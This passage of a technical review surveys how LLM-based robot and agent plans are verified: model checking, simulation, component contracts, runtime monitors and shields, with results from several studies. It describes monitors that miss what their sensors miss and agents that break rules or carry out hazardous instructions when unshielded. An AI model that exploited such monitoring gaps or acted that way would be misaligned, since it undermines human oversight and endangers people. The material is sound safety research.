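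A plan can also have little effect on what a robot arm does. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026), a planner gives target positions to a second network that controls the arm. Erasing the final target changed the arm's actions only 0.6% as much as drawing new random numbers did. In an experiment cited in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), another arm-controlling model responded to the names of objects in its reasoning but not to the order of the steps. Correcting "place, then pick" to "pick, then place" would therefore change such a model's actions very little.

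SEAL requires only that the outcome match the text of the robot's plan, whatever caused that outcome. An engineer who wants to correct a robot by editing its plan, or to learn from the plan why the robot crashed, can do so only if the text influences the robot's movement.

### Faithful execution of a wrong plan

R compares the outcome with the written step, not with the user's goal or a safety rule. If the hospital robot overlooks the nurse behind the trolley and writes "the corridor is clear, so I will enter", driving in matches that step perfectly. Checking for agreement can even make a system less safe. If a driving model writes that it will continue, but five of its ten proposed paths brake for a pedestrian missing from the text, a judge that checks for agreement will reject those five.

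SEAL's familiar tasks couldn't reveal this problem because the plans there were always right. The driving results hint at it. Adding the reward for agreement greatly improved the match between text and path but didn't reduce close encounters, which fell only when Cao and colleagues also rewarded safety directly.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues for this reason that agreement is necessary but not sufficient. It describes a critic trained to score whether the written reasoning fits what the cameras show and whether each step follows from the last. Using those scores as a reward improved the paper's measure of faithfulness by 4% over training for agreement, with competitive driving performance. But the critic can check the reasoning only against the camera images, so it can't help when the trolley hides the nurse completely.

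## Combining the checks before execution

Comparing a robot's movements with its written plan helps only if the plan is right. Model checking and simulation can each test the plan, and an engineer can use a failure found by one to correct the plan or model that the other uses.

### The combined procedure

1. The LLM writes a plan from the instruction and a description of the scene.
2. A translator, which may be another LLM, turns the plan into a controller C. The model of the world M and the specification Φ come from an engineer, or from the translator with an engineer's review.
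3. The model checker tests whether M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ. If not, it returns a counterexample, the LLM repairs the plan, and the procedure goes back to step 2.
4. If the plan passes, the simulator runs it from many starting conditions, and a program evaluates Φ on each trace. If every run satisfies Φ, the robot may start.
5. If a run violates Φ, the engineer finds the first change in the trace that M doesn't allow, adds it to M and goes back to step 3.

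Step 5 works because the model checker has already shown that no path through M ⊗ C violates Φ, so a simulated run that violates Φ can't be one of those paths. Either M lacks something that happened in the simulator, or the simulated robot didn't follow C, or the same word means different things in the two programs. The engineer has to rule out the third possibility first, by checking every point where one program passes information to another.

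| From and to | Information | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perception to LLM | Facts about the scene | Names of objects, size of possible errors, age of the observation |
| LLM to translator | Plan | Names of actions, their preconditions and effects |
| Translator to model checker | M, C and Φ | Names and meanings of propositions |
| Model checker to LLM | Counterexample | States of the model and steps of the plan |
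| Model checker to simulator | Approved plan and Φ | Units, time steps, deadlines, starting conditions |
| Simulator to model | Trace that violates Φ | Thresholds that turn positions into propositions |

Suppose the simulator labels the corridor as occupied once the centre of a person's body is past the barrier, while the engineer who wrote M meant any part of the body. A porter with one foot in the corridor then makes *occupied* true in M and false in the simulator. Time steps can differ too. If the simulator records 20 states per second and M has one state per decision, the operator X ("in the next state") refers to a state 0.05 seconds later in the simulator and perhaps several seconds later in M. If the simulator adds a two-minute deadline to F *delivered*, a late delivery fails the simulator's check without revealing any error in M.

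### One round in the corridor

The hospital robot's LLM initially plans for the robot to look and then go. The model checker returns the same counterexample as before, and the LLM adds closing the barrier as the first step. In M, the barrier is closed as soon as the robot sends the command, so the new plan passes.

In the simulator, the bar takes four seconds to come down, and in some runs a porter ducks under it after the robot has looked. M doesn't allow this, so the engineer splits *closed* into two states, *closing* and *down*. People can still get in during *closing*, which can last any number of steps, but not during *down*. The model checker now rejects the plan, so the LLM adds a wait until a sensor confirms that the bar is down. The revised plan passes both checks.

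The corrected model covers more than the run that prompted the correction. If the LLM had only added a four-second wait, the simulator would have passed the plan, but the model checker would have rejected it because a bar in another corridor might take six seconds. The model still doesn't cover the nurse behind the trolley, because that requires adding the camera's error rates to M.

A program can make some of these corrections itself. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a system that models the ARC-AGI-3 games as a program and compares every new state with the program's prediction. After a mismatch, it abandons the rest of its plan and keeps the mismatch as a counterexample to the model. If only one variable was wrong, it first repairs that variable's rule. In the corridor, that would be the rule for when *occupied* can become true. But a robot's simulator can also be wrong, and a correction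 based on an accident that only happens in simulation would make the model checker reject good plans.

### Repairing a plan from a counterexample

Plans from fairly recent LLMs still need a lot of repair. In *SIMMER* (2026), which tests plans in a simulated world, 83% to 89% of the plans from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 contained at least one failure. Between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure, which appears later in the plan than the step that caused it. A counterexample is more useful than a bare rejection for repairing these plans, because it gives the whole path to the failure, including the step that caused it.

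Researchers have tried several ways of making this feedback more useful. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) simulates the plan one step at a time to find the first invalid action, so that the correction can address it. In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026), the LLM writes a heuristic, a function that guides a planning program's search. When the heuristic fails, the LLM receives the state where the failure occurred, the possible next states, and all its earlier attempts with their failures, so that it can avoid repeating a mistake.

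Some repairs don't need an LLM. If a robot can't grasp an object because it is too far away, the system in *GAVEL* (2026) inserts a step that moves the robot closer. If the object is in a closed container, the system inserts steps to go to the container and open it. The LLM receives only the failures that such rules can't fix. Because one repair can break another part of the plan, the system also keeps the best earlier version.

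An LLM may also rule out a counterexample without fixing its cause. If the trace shows somebody stepping in after the system looks, the LLM may add a second look. The checker then returns a longer trace in which somebody steps in after the second look, and the same can happen however many looks the LLM adds. Closing the barrier prevents all these traces because nobody can then step in.

### Dennis and colleagues: separate proofs for decisions and physics

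Researchers were combining model checking with other kinds of analysis well before LLMs could plan. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) checked decision-making programs that store explicit beliefs and goals. They proved that the program never chooses something it believes to be bad, rather than that nothing bad ever happens. This doesn't require a detailed model of the world. The model checker gives the program every relevant combination of sensor reports and explores how the program responds.

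One of their examples is a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for somebody buried after an earthquake. The model checker proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes that it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, Dennis and colleagues added three assumptions:

- the robot believes it sees a person exactly when they are in the same square;
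- the robot is always right about which square it is in;
- the person doesn't move.

If the robot never saw the person, it would visit every square, including the person's, where its sensor would detect them, which is a contradiction. The proof fails if the person can move, because the robot and the person may never be in the same square at the same time.

The same method found real errors in satellite control software that the team had already tested in simulation and on physical equipment. The model checker found cases in which information changed unusually fast, such as a thruster that broke again just after a repair, and the programmers had to add new rules for them. A check with no thruster failures covered 33 states in 10 seconds, while one that allowed any of three thrusters to fail covered 16,609 states in 79 minutes.

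In a third example, a car's cruise control, the belief *safe* connects the two kinds of proof. Other researchers had proved that a car won't hit the one in front if it accelerates only when a formula for the distance between them holds. Dennis and colleagues proved that their program accelerates only when it has the belief *safe*, which a separate calculation sets according to that formula. The checker included the case in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once.

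None of these checks covers the sensors or motors. But the final theorem lists what this hardware must do, so an engineer can see what remains to be tested.

### T³ Planner: a check after each stage

*T³ Planner* (Li and Zhao, 2025) splits an LLM's planning into three stages and checks each one. In one task, based on a computer game, a robot has to collect keys, go through locked doors and reach its goals within a time limit without touching the walls.

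The LLM first lists the places to visit. A logical check removes the time limits from the STL formula and calculates the list's robustness, which can catch a plan to visit a door before fetching its key. The LLM then gives each place a time, and a temporal check uses the full formula, which catches a 40-second schedule for a task with a 30-second limit. Finally, the LLM writes a Python program that steers the robot. The motion check tests whether the program runs and whether a simulated robot satisfies the formulas in a library of test cases. This can catch a program that makes the robot cut a corner and hit a wall. If a check fails, the LLM tries again with the failed attempt in its prompt.

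Li and Zhao tested the system on 1,000 tasks in three simulated settings. They compared it with AutoTAMP, in which an LLM translates the instruction into STL and a conventional program plans the route.

| System | Household | Keys and doors | Navigation with recharging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTAMP, GPT-4o | 57% | 61% | 50% |
| T³ Planner, GPT-4o | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| T³ Planner, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 98% | 97% |
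| T³ Planner, small Qwen3-4B | 93% | 97% | 92% |

The small model, which had extra training on Gemini's reasoning, produced encouraging results for robots that can't rely on a large model. The comparison with AutoTAMP is uneven because T³ Planner received formulas that people had checked, while most of AutoTAMP's failures came from mistranslated formulas. Some of the 30 to 35 percentage point gap between the two GPT-4o systems must therefore come from the better formulas.

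An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its effect, supports this. When Li and Zhao took the formula out of GPT-4o's prompt, success on the keys-and-doors tasks fell from 96% to 22%, though it fell only slightly in the other two settings. The formula helps the LLM plan when the order of the steps matters. But Li and Zhao didn't report results for a version without the three checks, so it is unclear how much the checks contribute.

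All the tests used flat maps where the system knew the position of every room and obstacle. No check covers perception or a person who walks into the robot's path after planning ends. The translation from English also depends entirely on the people who reviewed it.

### An ontology that explains its objections

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and how they relate. Wu and colleagues used one for the safety rules in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, so a rule about metal in a running microwave applies to every object the scene description classifies as metal.

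When the logic program described earlier rejects a plan, it turns its proof into a diagnostic report that links the action to the rule and the hazard. The LLM then repairs the plan or gives up.

The table compares versions of the system on *SafeAgentBench*, the household test described earlier.

| Version | Hazardous actions | Goals achieved | Safe tasks wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% |
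| LLM with the rules in its prompt | 0.9% | 70.5% | 21.4% |
| Logic program that only rejects plans | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% |
| LLM with a diagnostic report, no loop | 0% | 76.8% | 14.4% |
| Full system | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% |

A rejection without an explanation was as safe as one with an explanation, but it led the LLM to abandon many tasks it could have completed. The explanation therefore mainly helps the robot finish its work. The repeated loop added little on these tasks. An LLM given the diagnostic report without the loop achieved almost as many goals and rejected fewer safe tasks.

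The rules matter more than the loop. With only the rules that an LLM had drafted from safety documents, 11.0% of plans were still hazardous, hardly better than with no rules. With only the manually written rules, 1.0% were hazardous. The LLM-drafted rules covered chemicals and food hygiene, which the benchmark barely tests, so they may still be useful elsewhere, but a rate of 0% depends on having rules for the hazards that occur. Even with the full system, 1.3% of plans were hazardous when the planner was the weaker Qwen-72B.

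Perception is the largest gap. For the main tests, people corrected the scene descriptions by hand. The system's own vision models described 30 test scenes with an average accuracy of 76.3%. When Wu and colleagues inserted contradictions, such as an object made of both plastic and metal, the program always detected them and asked a question. An error that contradicts nothing, such as leaving a bottle of bleach out of the description, would not trigger a question. The ontology also leaves out friction and other continuous physics, so the check doesn't cover how the robot carries out the plan.

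### VerifyLLM: an LLM as the checker

*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses an LLM to check plans and LTL only to guide the checking. An LLM first translates the task into an LTL formula, and the program Spot tests whether the formula is well formed. An LLM then goes through the plan action by action. For each action, it receives the neighbouring actions, usually up to five on each side, and the propositions in the formula. It then decides whether to keep the action, remove it, move it or add a missing step. The system repeats this process until the plan stops changing.

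For "heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve).

The formula requires all three things to happen but doesn't specify their order, so a robot that serves an empty cup and then adds the tea satisfies it. The LLM has to work out the order from its general knowledge. No program checks whether the finished plan satisfies the formula.

Grigorev and colleagues tested the system on plans that very small language models had written for 71 household instructions. They compared each plan with a reference plan.

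| Version | Missing actions per plan | Order errors per plan |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM check | 10.28 | 16.48 |
| Claude as checker, no LTL | 10.25 | 9.80 |
| Claude as checker, with LTL | 10.17 | 9.47 |

Nearly all the improvement came from Claude, and LTL added very little. Grigorev and colleagues call both components critical, but these figures don't support that for LTL. The error counts are also rough because they come from comparing each plan with a reference position by position. One missing step at the start can make every later step count as out of order, and a good plan that differs from the reference scores badly.

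VerifyLLM is therefore close to an ordinary LLM judge and has the same gaps. Neither a model checker nor a simulator tests the result, and nothing checks perception or movement. The narrow window also keeps the LLM from checking distant steps together, such as when the hospital robot closes the barrier in step 2 and should reopen it in step 15.

### Contracts between components

All three designs take the description of the scene as given. Assume-guarantee contracts can connect perception to the rest of the system without putting everything into one large model. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and a component satisfies it if G holds whenever A does. The engineer checks each component against its contract, then proves that the contracts together imply the system's requirement.

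Components can break each other's assumptions. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) describes a simulated warehouse robot that must stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker crossing its route, then stop at a dock. An LLM writes the controller, which turns the route and sensor reports into speed and turning commands. The perception system guarantees accurate positions for people only while the robot turns slowly, because otherwise its camera image and laser scan don't line up. A controller that swerves sharply to avoid the worker could therefore make the worker's reported position wrong just when the controller needs it. A prompt that mentions only the dock and the 0.40 metres omits the limit on turning speed.

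Damera and colleagues calculate the controller's contract from the others, using an operation called the quotient. The controller may assume that the environment behaves as specified and that the other components keep their contracts. In return, it must

- make the system meet its requirement;
- keep the other components' assumptions true.

The second item produces a rule that the robot may turn at no more than 0.8 radians per second (about 46 degrees per second) while a person is in view. The rule limits the controller's own commands, so the controller can follow it even if perception is wrong. This avoids a circular argument in which accurate perception depends on a careful controller, which in turn depends on accurate perception.

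The contract also has to allow for errors and delays. Suppose a reported distance can be 0.10 metres too large, the report is 0.40 seconds old and the next command comes 0.05 seconds later. In those 0.45 seconds, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and a worker walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second come about 0.86 metres closer. To guarantee a true distance of 0.40 metres, the controller needs a reported distance of at least

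0.40 + 0.10 + 0.86 = 1.36 metres.

Damera and colleagues add small tolerances for both movements. A controller that treats the report as exact and current could come far too close while appearing to obey the rule.

Testing the controller with perfect stand-ins for the other components can't reveal these failures. For example, a perfect camera reports the right position however fast the robot turns. Damera and colleagues prove that no number of such tests can always distinguish a sound controller from one that fails in the real system. Their hand-written controller met the whole contract in 30 simulated episodes, so meeting it is possible. Its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the earlier formula for runs without failures.

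Contracts can also hold with a probability instead of always. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, combine proofs, simulated tests and manufacturers' guarantees for a car's emergency brakes. If one contract holds with probability at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1,

because the chance that at least one fails is no more than the sum of their failure chances. In their example, the brakes slow the car as promised with probability at least 99%, with 99.9% confidence. If tests showed that perception works with probability at least 98%, with 95% confidence, the combined figure would be 97%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the confidence is 0.999 × 0.95, or about 94.9%.

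The car uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers guarantee that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate in clear air. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is too, whatever the camera's reading. Vin and colleagues prove this case and run their simulated tests on the others. They report that this gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole car with the same amount of computation. But the sensors are simple. Even the camera's reading is just the true distance plus a small random error, so the study tests the method of combining evidence but not a real vision network.

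The contract for a real network has to allow more than one report for the same true state. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a perception contract as a map from each true state to a set of reports that includes those the network can produce. In the corridor, the set for a person behind a trolley would have to include "clear", and a planner that relies on a single look would then fail its proof.

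### A shared description of the world

Contracts are easier to combine if the components describe the world in the same terms. In their agenda for embodied AI, Zheng and colleagues propose that testing, verification and monitoring share symbolic representations. One example is a scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene with their properties and relations. The graph should also record uncertainty, so that the planner can distinguish an empty corridor from one that the camera can't fully see.

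Zheng and colleagues also want results to flow back. Tests would reveal cases missing from the formal model, and monitoring would reveal assumptions that fail in use. In the hospital, the engineer would add *closing* to the shared description once, and the LLM, the model checker and the simulator would all use it. Zheng and colleagues also want developers to document each system's assumptions, error bounds and known limitations in a standard form.

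The agenda contains no experiments to test this proposal, but other work has tested parts of it. The ontology experiments show that a symbolic scene can support checking and repair when people have corrected it, and the braking study shows that contracts can combine different kinds of evidence in a small simulated system. The report of the research meeting on LLMs and verification, also by Zheng and colleagues, describes a drone that builds a symbolic description of possible landing sites and tests the sites against safety rules that an LLM writes and people review. According to the report, which gives no figures, this was safer than methods that used only neural networks.

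The meeting's participants also warned that information can get lost when a system turns sensor data into symbols, and again when it turns symbols into movements. Sharing the symbols doesn't prevent this and may hide it. In the corridor, the engineer discovered the slow bar because the simulator and the model gave different results. If both had described a barrier only as open or closed, their results would have matched, and the robot would have driven at the porter.

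## Monitoring the system while it runs

The engineer found out about the slow bar only because the simulator happened to include it. If the simulator had left it out, a sensor on the real bar could have signaled to the robot that the bar was still coming down. A runtime monitor is a program that uses such observations to check a running system against its specification. If it can also block or replace actions, engineers call it a shield.

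A verification result that was correct before the robot started can go out of date, for example when the brakes wear or the LLM writes a new plan after a restart. A shield checks each action just before the robot takes it, so it doesn't need the plan.

### From events to a verdict

A monitor first uses thresholds, like those that label a simulated trace, to turn events such as sensor readings and motor commands into propositions. An automaton that tracks the formula then updates its state with each new set of propositions, so the monitor stores only the history needed to check the formula.

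The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain that some verdicts are inconclusive because the monitor has to give them before the run is over. One bad step violates G(enter → not occupied), but no number of good steps can confirm it, because the next one might be bad. A single delivery confirms F *delivered*, but no number of steps without one can violate it, so it needs a deadline here, as it did in simulation.

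*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an automaton for rules with a deadline. Suppose the bar must be down within six seconds of the command to close it, and the monitor reads the sensor once a second. The automaton starts in *idle*. The command moves it to *wait(6)*, and the number drops by one each second that the bar is not down. If the bar comes down before the countdown runs out, the automaton returns to *idle*; otherwise, it moves to *violated* and stays there.

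The published countdown allows one step too many. It reaches *wait(0)* at second 6, when the deadline expires, but a bar that comes down at second 7 still returns the automaton to *idle*. In the researchers' driving tests a step lasts 0.1 seconds, so the extra step hardly matters for a ten-second deadline. It matters more for one of their rules, which allows only two steps, because the automaton gives the car three.

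A shield has to work out which state the automaton would reach if the robot took the proposed action. It can then allow the action, replace it or stop the robot. Stopping is a good default only where standing still is safe, which it isn't for a car on a railway crossing.

### Four steps at the corridor

Suppose the hospital robot may enter only if the bar is down and the latest look since it came down showed a clear corridor. The automaton for this rule has three states. It stays in *open* until the bar comes down, then moves to *down*, and moves to *checked* when a look shows a clear corridor. If a later look shows somebody, it returns to *down*, and if the bar goes up, it returns to *open*. The shield allows the robot to enter only when the automaton is in *checked*.

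This rule relies on the camera, so the hospital also installs light beams that count people in and out at both ends. Let *inside* be true when more people have gone in than come out. The perception assumption is then

G(inside → occupied),

where *occupied* is what the camera reports. The shield checks the statement in brackets at every step.

| Step | Bar | Camera | Light beams | Automaton | LLM proposes | Shield |
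|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | clear | nobody inside | *open* | enter | replaces it with "close the barrier" |
| 2 | closing | occupied | one person inside | *open* | wait | allows it |
| 3 | down | clear | one person inside | *checked* | enter | stops the robot |
| 4 | down | clear | nobody inside | *checked* | enter | allows it |

In step 2 a porter ducks under the bar, and in step 3 is standing behind the linen trolley. The corridor rule alone would let the robot in, because the rule's automaton has reached *checked*. The shield stops the robot because the beam and camera readings disagree. By step 4 the porter has left. The formula with G stays violated for the rest of the run, and the engineer should record the violation so that the camera's miss is added to its error counts.

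A monitor that reads only the camera repeats the camera's errors. It would have approved the planner's decision to enter in step 3, because both would have received the same false proposition. The beams help because a trolley doesn't hide people from them. If they miss 1% of people, independently of the camera's 2%, and somebody is in the corridor on 30% of arrivals, the robot enters wrongly with probability 0.3 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.00006. At 50 deliveries a day, that is about once every eleven months, compared with once every three or four days with a single camera look and no beams. The beams can also miss somebody leaving, and the robot would then wait until a person reset the counter.

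Many robots have no second sensor of this kind. Their monitors can still check whether current conditions match those in which the camera was tested, for example whether the corridor is bright enough and the last image recent enough. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) describes monitors that avoid false verdicts when they can't observe everything, and that choose which propositions to observe when resources are limited. A robot with one movable camera could use such a monitor to direct the camera behind the trolley.

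### Rules for the next action

Engineers can also write a shield as a list of rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One rule for a household robot triggers on "pour" and stops the robot if the target is not on a list of things that may get wet. Enforcement can instead mean asking the user, having the LLM reconsider, or carrying out a fixed action.

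In tests on ten kinds of household hazard, a robot without hand-written rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category. With the rules, it carried out none, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The researchers had written their own rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. When the LLM o1 wrote rules from a few examples instead, about 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

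Asking the user takes up their attention. In tests with an agent that writes and runs code, the rules flagged 333 programs, and the researchers found 58 harmless and let them run.

### Predicting a violation

A rule that checks the next action may trigger too late. For example, if a car is about to hit another one, there may be no action left that prevents the collision. ProbGuard therefore estimates the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ.

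ProbGuard first records the system's runs and describes each moment with a few propositions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false propositions is a state, and ProbGuard builds a Markov chain by counting how often each state follows another. In the household tests, it adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move it has never recorded doesn't get probability 0. If the robot has left a state 20 times and could go to three others, a move that never occurred gets probability 1/23, or about 4%. PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If the robot is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, that probability might be 0.86. This is below a threshold of θ = 0.9, so ProbGuard would add a warning to the LLM's prompt.

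ProbGuard was tested in seven simulated driving scenarios with Apollo, a driving system without an LLM. With the threshold θ set to 0.3, it warned before every violation and gave no false alarms on safe runs. The average warning time per scenario ranged from 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds the computation takes, to 15.84 seconds. In one of the two collision scenarios it was 0.34 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but θ = 0.5 also raised false alarms on 75% of the safe runs and θ = 0.7 on all of them. The monitor takes its propositions from Apollo's perception, so if Apollo misses a pedestrian, the prediction leaves the pedestrian out too.

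For household tasks, the team compared stopping the robot with warning the LLM, which was GPT-4o-mini.

| Response and threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The system completed about as many tasks with the warning as it did when stopped at θ = 0.3, with half as many unsafe runs. But the warning didn't turn unsafe runs into successes. Without a monitor, the percentages of unsafe runs and completed tasks add up to 100%, so the completed tasks were presumably the safe ones. With the warning, the share of tasks completed fell, and about 38% of runs were neither unsafe nor completed.

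The probabilities are also rough. The team used 30 recorded runs for a household task, but would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 to be 95% confident that an estimate was within 0.1 of the true value. The results suggest that rough estimates can be useful, but θ = 0.9 doesn't mean that the robot has a 90% chance of staying safe.

### Trying an action on a copy

Actions that are each harmless can break a rule in combination. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that organises medical evacuations and may share a casualty's record only with certain facilities. The agent may also open a data channel to a partner organisation that is not one of them, but if the record is on a connected computer, the partner can then receive it.

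Their shield keeps a model of the world and tries each action on a copy of it. It then works out where the record could travel through the open channels, and checks that the necessary approvals came first and that the text contains nothing forbidden. The real action goes ahead only if the copy passes. Formulas and simple programs do most of this checking in about five microseconds per event, which is much faster than asking a vision-language model to judge a simulated outcome.

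The researchers designed nine harmful and nine legitimate action sequences for the test. A guard that judged each action alone let six of the harmful sequences through and refused a step in three of the legitimate ones. The full shield, at its strictest setting, made no mistakes on any of the 18 sequences.

Kekatos and colleagues then ran 400 simulated missions with a planner that wasn't given the rules. Without the shield, the planner broke the rules in 77% of missions and delivered the record in all of them. With the shield, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85%. The shield blocked at least one action in 308 missions, and 80.5% of these still ended in a delivery that followed the rules. In the other 60, no permitted facility was within reach, so ending without a delivery was correct.

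This planner was a fixed program that responded sensibly to every refusal. If the destination was wrong, it tried the next facility, and if an approval was missing, it requested one. An LLM might not do this. A small LLM never broke the rules with the shield on, but it ran only 12 missions per condition.

The copy is also only as accurate as the model behind it, which could contain the same mistake about the slow bar as M did. The shield must also cover every tool that can cause a forbidden effect. An audit found some tools that it didn't cover, and Kekatos and colleagues had to correct this after they had run most of their tests.

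### LLMs as judges of alarms

*AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to check a program's alarms, whereas the shields so far use programs to check what an LLM proposes. A neural network predicts the heading of a simulated underwater vehicle, and a program raises an alarm when the measured heading differs from the prediction by more than a set bound. A sharp turn can trigger the alarm as easily as a broken sensor, so three LLMs read the data and the written requirements and vote on whether the fault is real. If they vote that it isn't, the system retrains a copy of the network and adopts the copy if the alarm disappears.

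The full system judged the faults correctly in 89% to 100% of runs, across three manoeuvres tested 75 times each. The numerical check alone was correct in 45% of runs for hovering and 0% for the other two manoeuvres. With the LLMs but without the retraining, the system was correct in 73% to 99% of runs, so the LLMs account for most of the improvement. The result depended heavily on which LLM had which job, and swapping their jobs lowered the success rate from 100% to between 44% and 93%.

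The method is too slow to stop a vehicle in time. A new measurement arrives every 20 milliseconds, and resolving one that raises an alarm can take about six seconds. In the most complex mission, about half of the measurements raised an alarm. Even with the three LLMs working in parallel, voting on eight seconds of data would take more than five minutes. The method is better suited to sorting alarms after a test. The LLMs may also dismiss a real fault, and the system would then train its network to treat the fault as normal.

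### After a block

Dantas and colleagues call runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on LLM agents, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. An agent whose unsafe step is blocked still has to complete its task, and *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents did.

In one study, two small LLMs acted as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop in 2,970 simulated conversations. In some versions, the same LLM checked each proposed action, and the agent could revise any action that the check rejected. In the best case, the check blocked 94% of the unsafe actions. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. When the check intervened, the agent failed to find a safe alternative nearly 85% of the time. Conversations with the check also used 2.0 to 2.8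 times as many tokens.

This is partly because one missed violation makes the whole conversation unsafe. If an agent proposes ten unsafe actions and the check catches each with probability 0.94, it catches all ten only 54% of the time. The actual results were much worse, so the misses probably weren't independent.

Blocking didn't cause the low figures, however. Agents safely completed only 0% to 2.6% of tasks without any check, and 0% to 5.3% with one. In this study, blocking rarely helped agents complete a task safely. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low because it comes from a single study that nobody has repeated.

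A shield can also help the agent find a permitted action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks each tool call while the LLM is still writing it. A rule might require the agent to identify a customer before opening that customer's order. A solver tests whether the calls so far, together with the new one, could still be part of a run that satisfies all the rules. If not, Agent-C goes back to the faulty part and has the LLM choose different tokens until the call complies. For models whose providers don't give access to token probabilities, it asks for a new call instead. If no attempt succeeds, it returns an error and changes nothing.

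The researchers used τ-bench, the same benchmark as Sah and colleagues, but with other LLMs. The table shows the share of tasks that the agents completed while following the rules. For AgentSpec, they wrote the same rules in its language and set it to reject any call that broke them.

| LLM and task | No shield | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, shop | 11.3% | 29.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
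| Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | not tested | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | not tested | 80.5% |

Agent-C raised task success in every setting and followed the rules in every run. The gains were much larger for the small LLMs, which broke the rules more often without a shield. AgentSpec outperformed it in one setting, so replacing calls isn't always better than rejecting them. With Qwen3-8B, Kamath and colleagues also tried asking for a new call instead of correcting the old one as the LLM wrote it. Task success in the shop still reached 36.5%, so most of the gain over having no shield came from checking calls exactly and letting the LLM try again. A smaller part came from correcting calls as they were written.

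The two studies can't be compared directly, because they used different LLMs and defined violations differently. But Qwen3-8B is smaller than either LLM that Sah and colleagues tested, so small models can evidently recover from a refusal when the check is exact and leads them to an allowed action. This is a reason to replace the hospital robot's "enter" with "close the barrier" rather than only refuse it.

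Agent-C can also look up its facts in a database that records who placed an order and how they paid, but the robot's shield has to get the value of *occupied* from a camera. Without the light beams, the shield could enforce the corridor rule in every run and still let the robot drive toward the porter if the camera missed the porter.

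## What limits the scale of combined verification

A shield checks one proposed action at a time, so its computation per step stays about the same however long the task lasts. Checking a plan before execution takes more computation as the plan gets longer, because the model checker has to cover everything that could happen during the plan and the simulator has to run the plan thousands of times. Most experiments so far have involved short plans and a single robot, which kept the amount of computation low.

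### The cost of one round

With *n* true-or-false propositions, a model can have up to 2ⁿ states. The corridor's two propositions allow four combinations, 30 allow about a billion and 40 allow about 1.1 trillion. A checker that handles a million states per second would need 18 minutes for 30 propositions, nearly 13 days for 40 and about 36 years for 50. A hospital model quickly reaches 30 propositions, for example with ten doors (open or closed), ten rooms (occupied or empty) and ten parcels (delivered or not).

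These are upper limits, because a checker only has to visit states that the system can reach. In the product of the corridor and its controller, four of the six pairs were reachable.

The length of the requirement matters too. Dantas and colleagues give the cost of checking an LTL formula as

|M| · 2^O(|φ|),

where |M| is the size of the model, |φ| is the length of the formula, and O(|φ|) means at most a constant times that length. The exponential comes from the automaton for the formula, which has to remember which parts of the formula still need to come true. Many useful rules need only a few automaton states, so the worst case is often avoidable. Suppose ten rules each need an automaton with two states. If an engineer joins them into one formula with "and", the automaton can have up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Checking the rules one after another takes ten passes with two states each and gives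 the same verdict.

If an LLM chooses the actions, it is usually the slowest part. At one second per state, roughly what Gross and colleagues measured for one small model, a million states take 11.6 days. A model that reasons at length before each answer can take minutes per state. Sending a thousand queries at once can cut the 11.6 days to 17 minutes, but the engineer still has to pay for a million answers.

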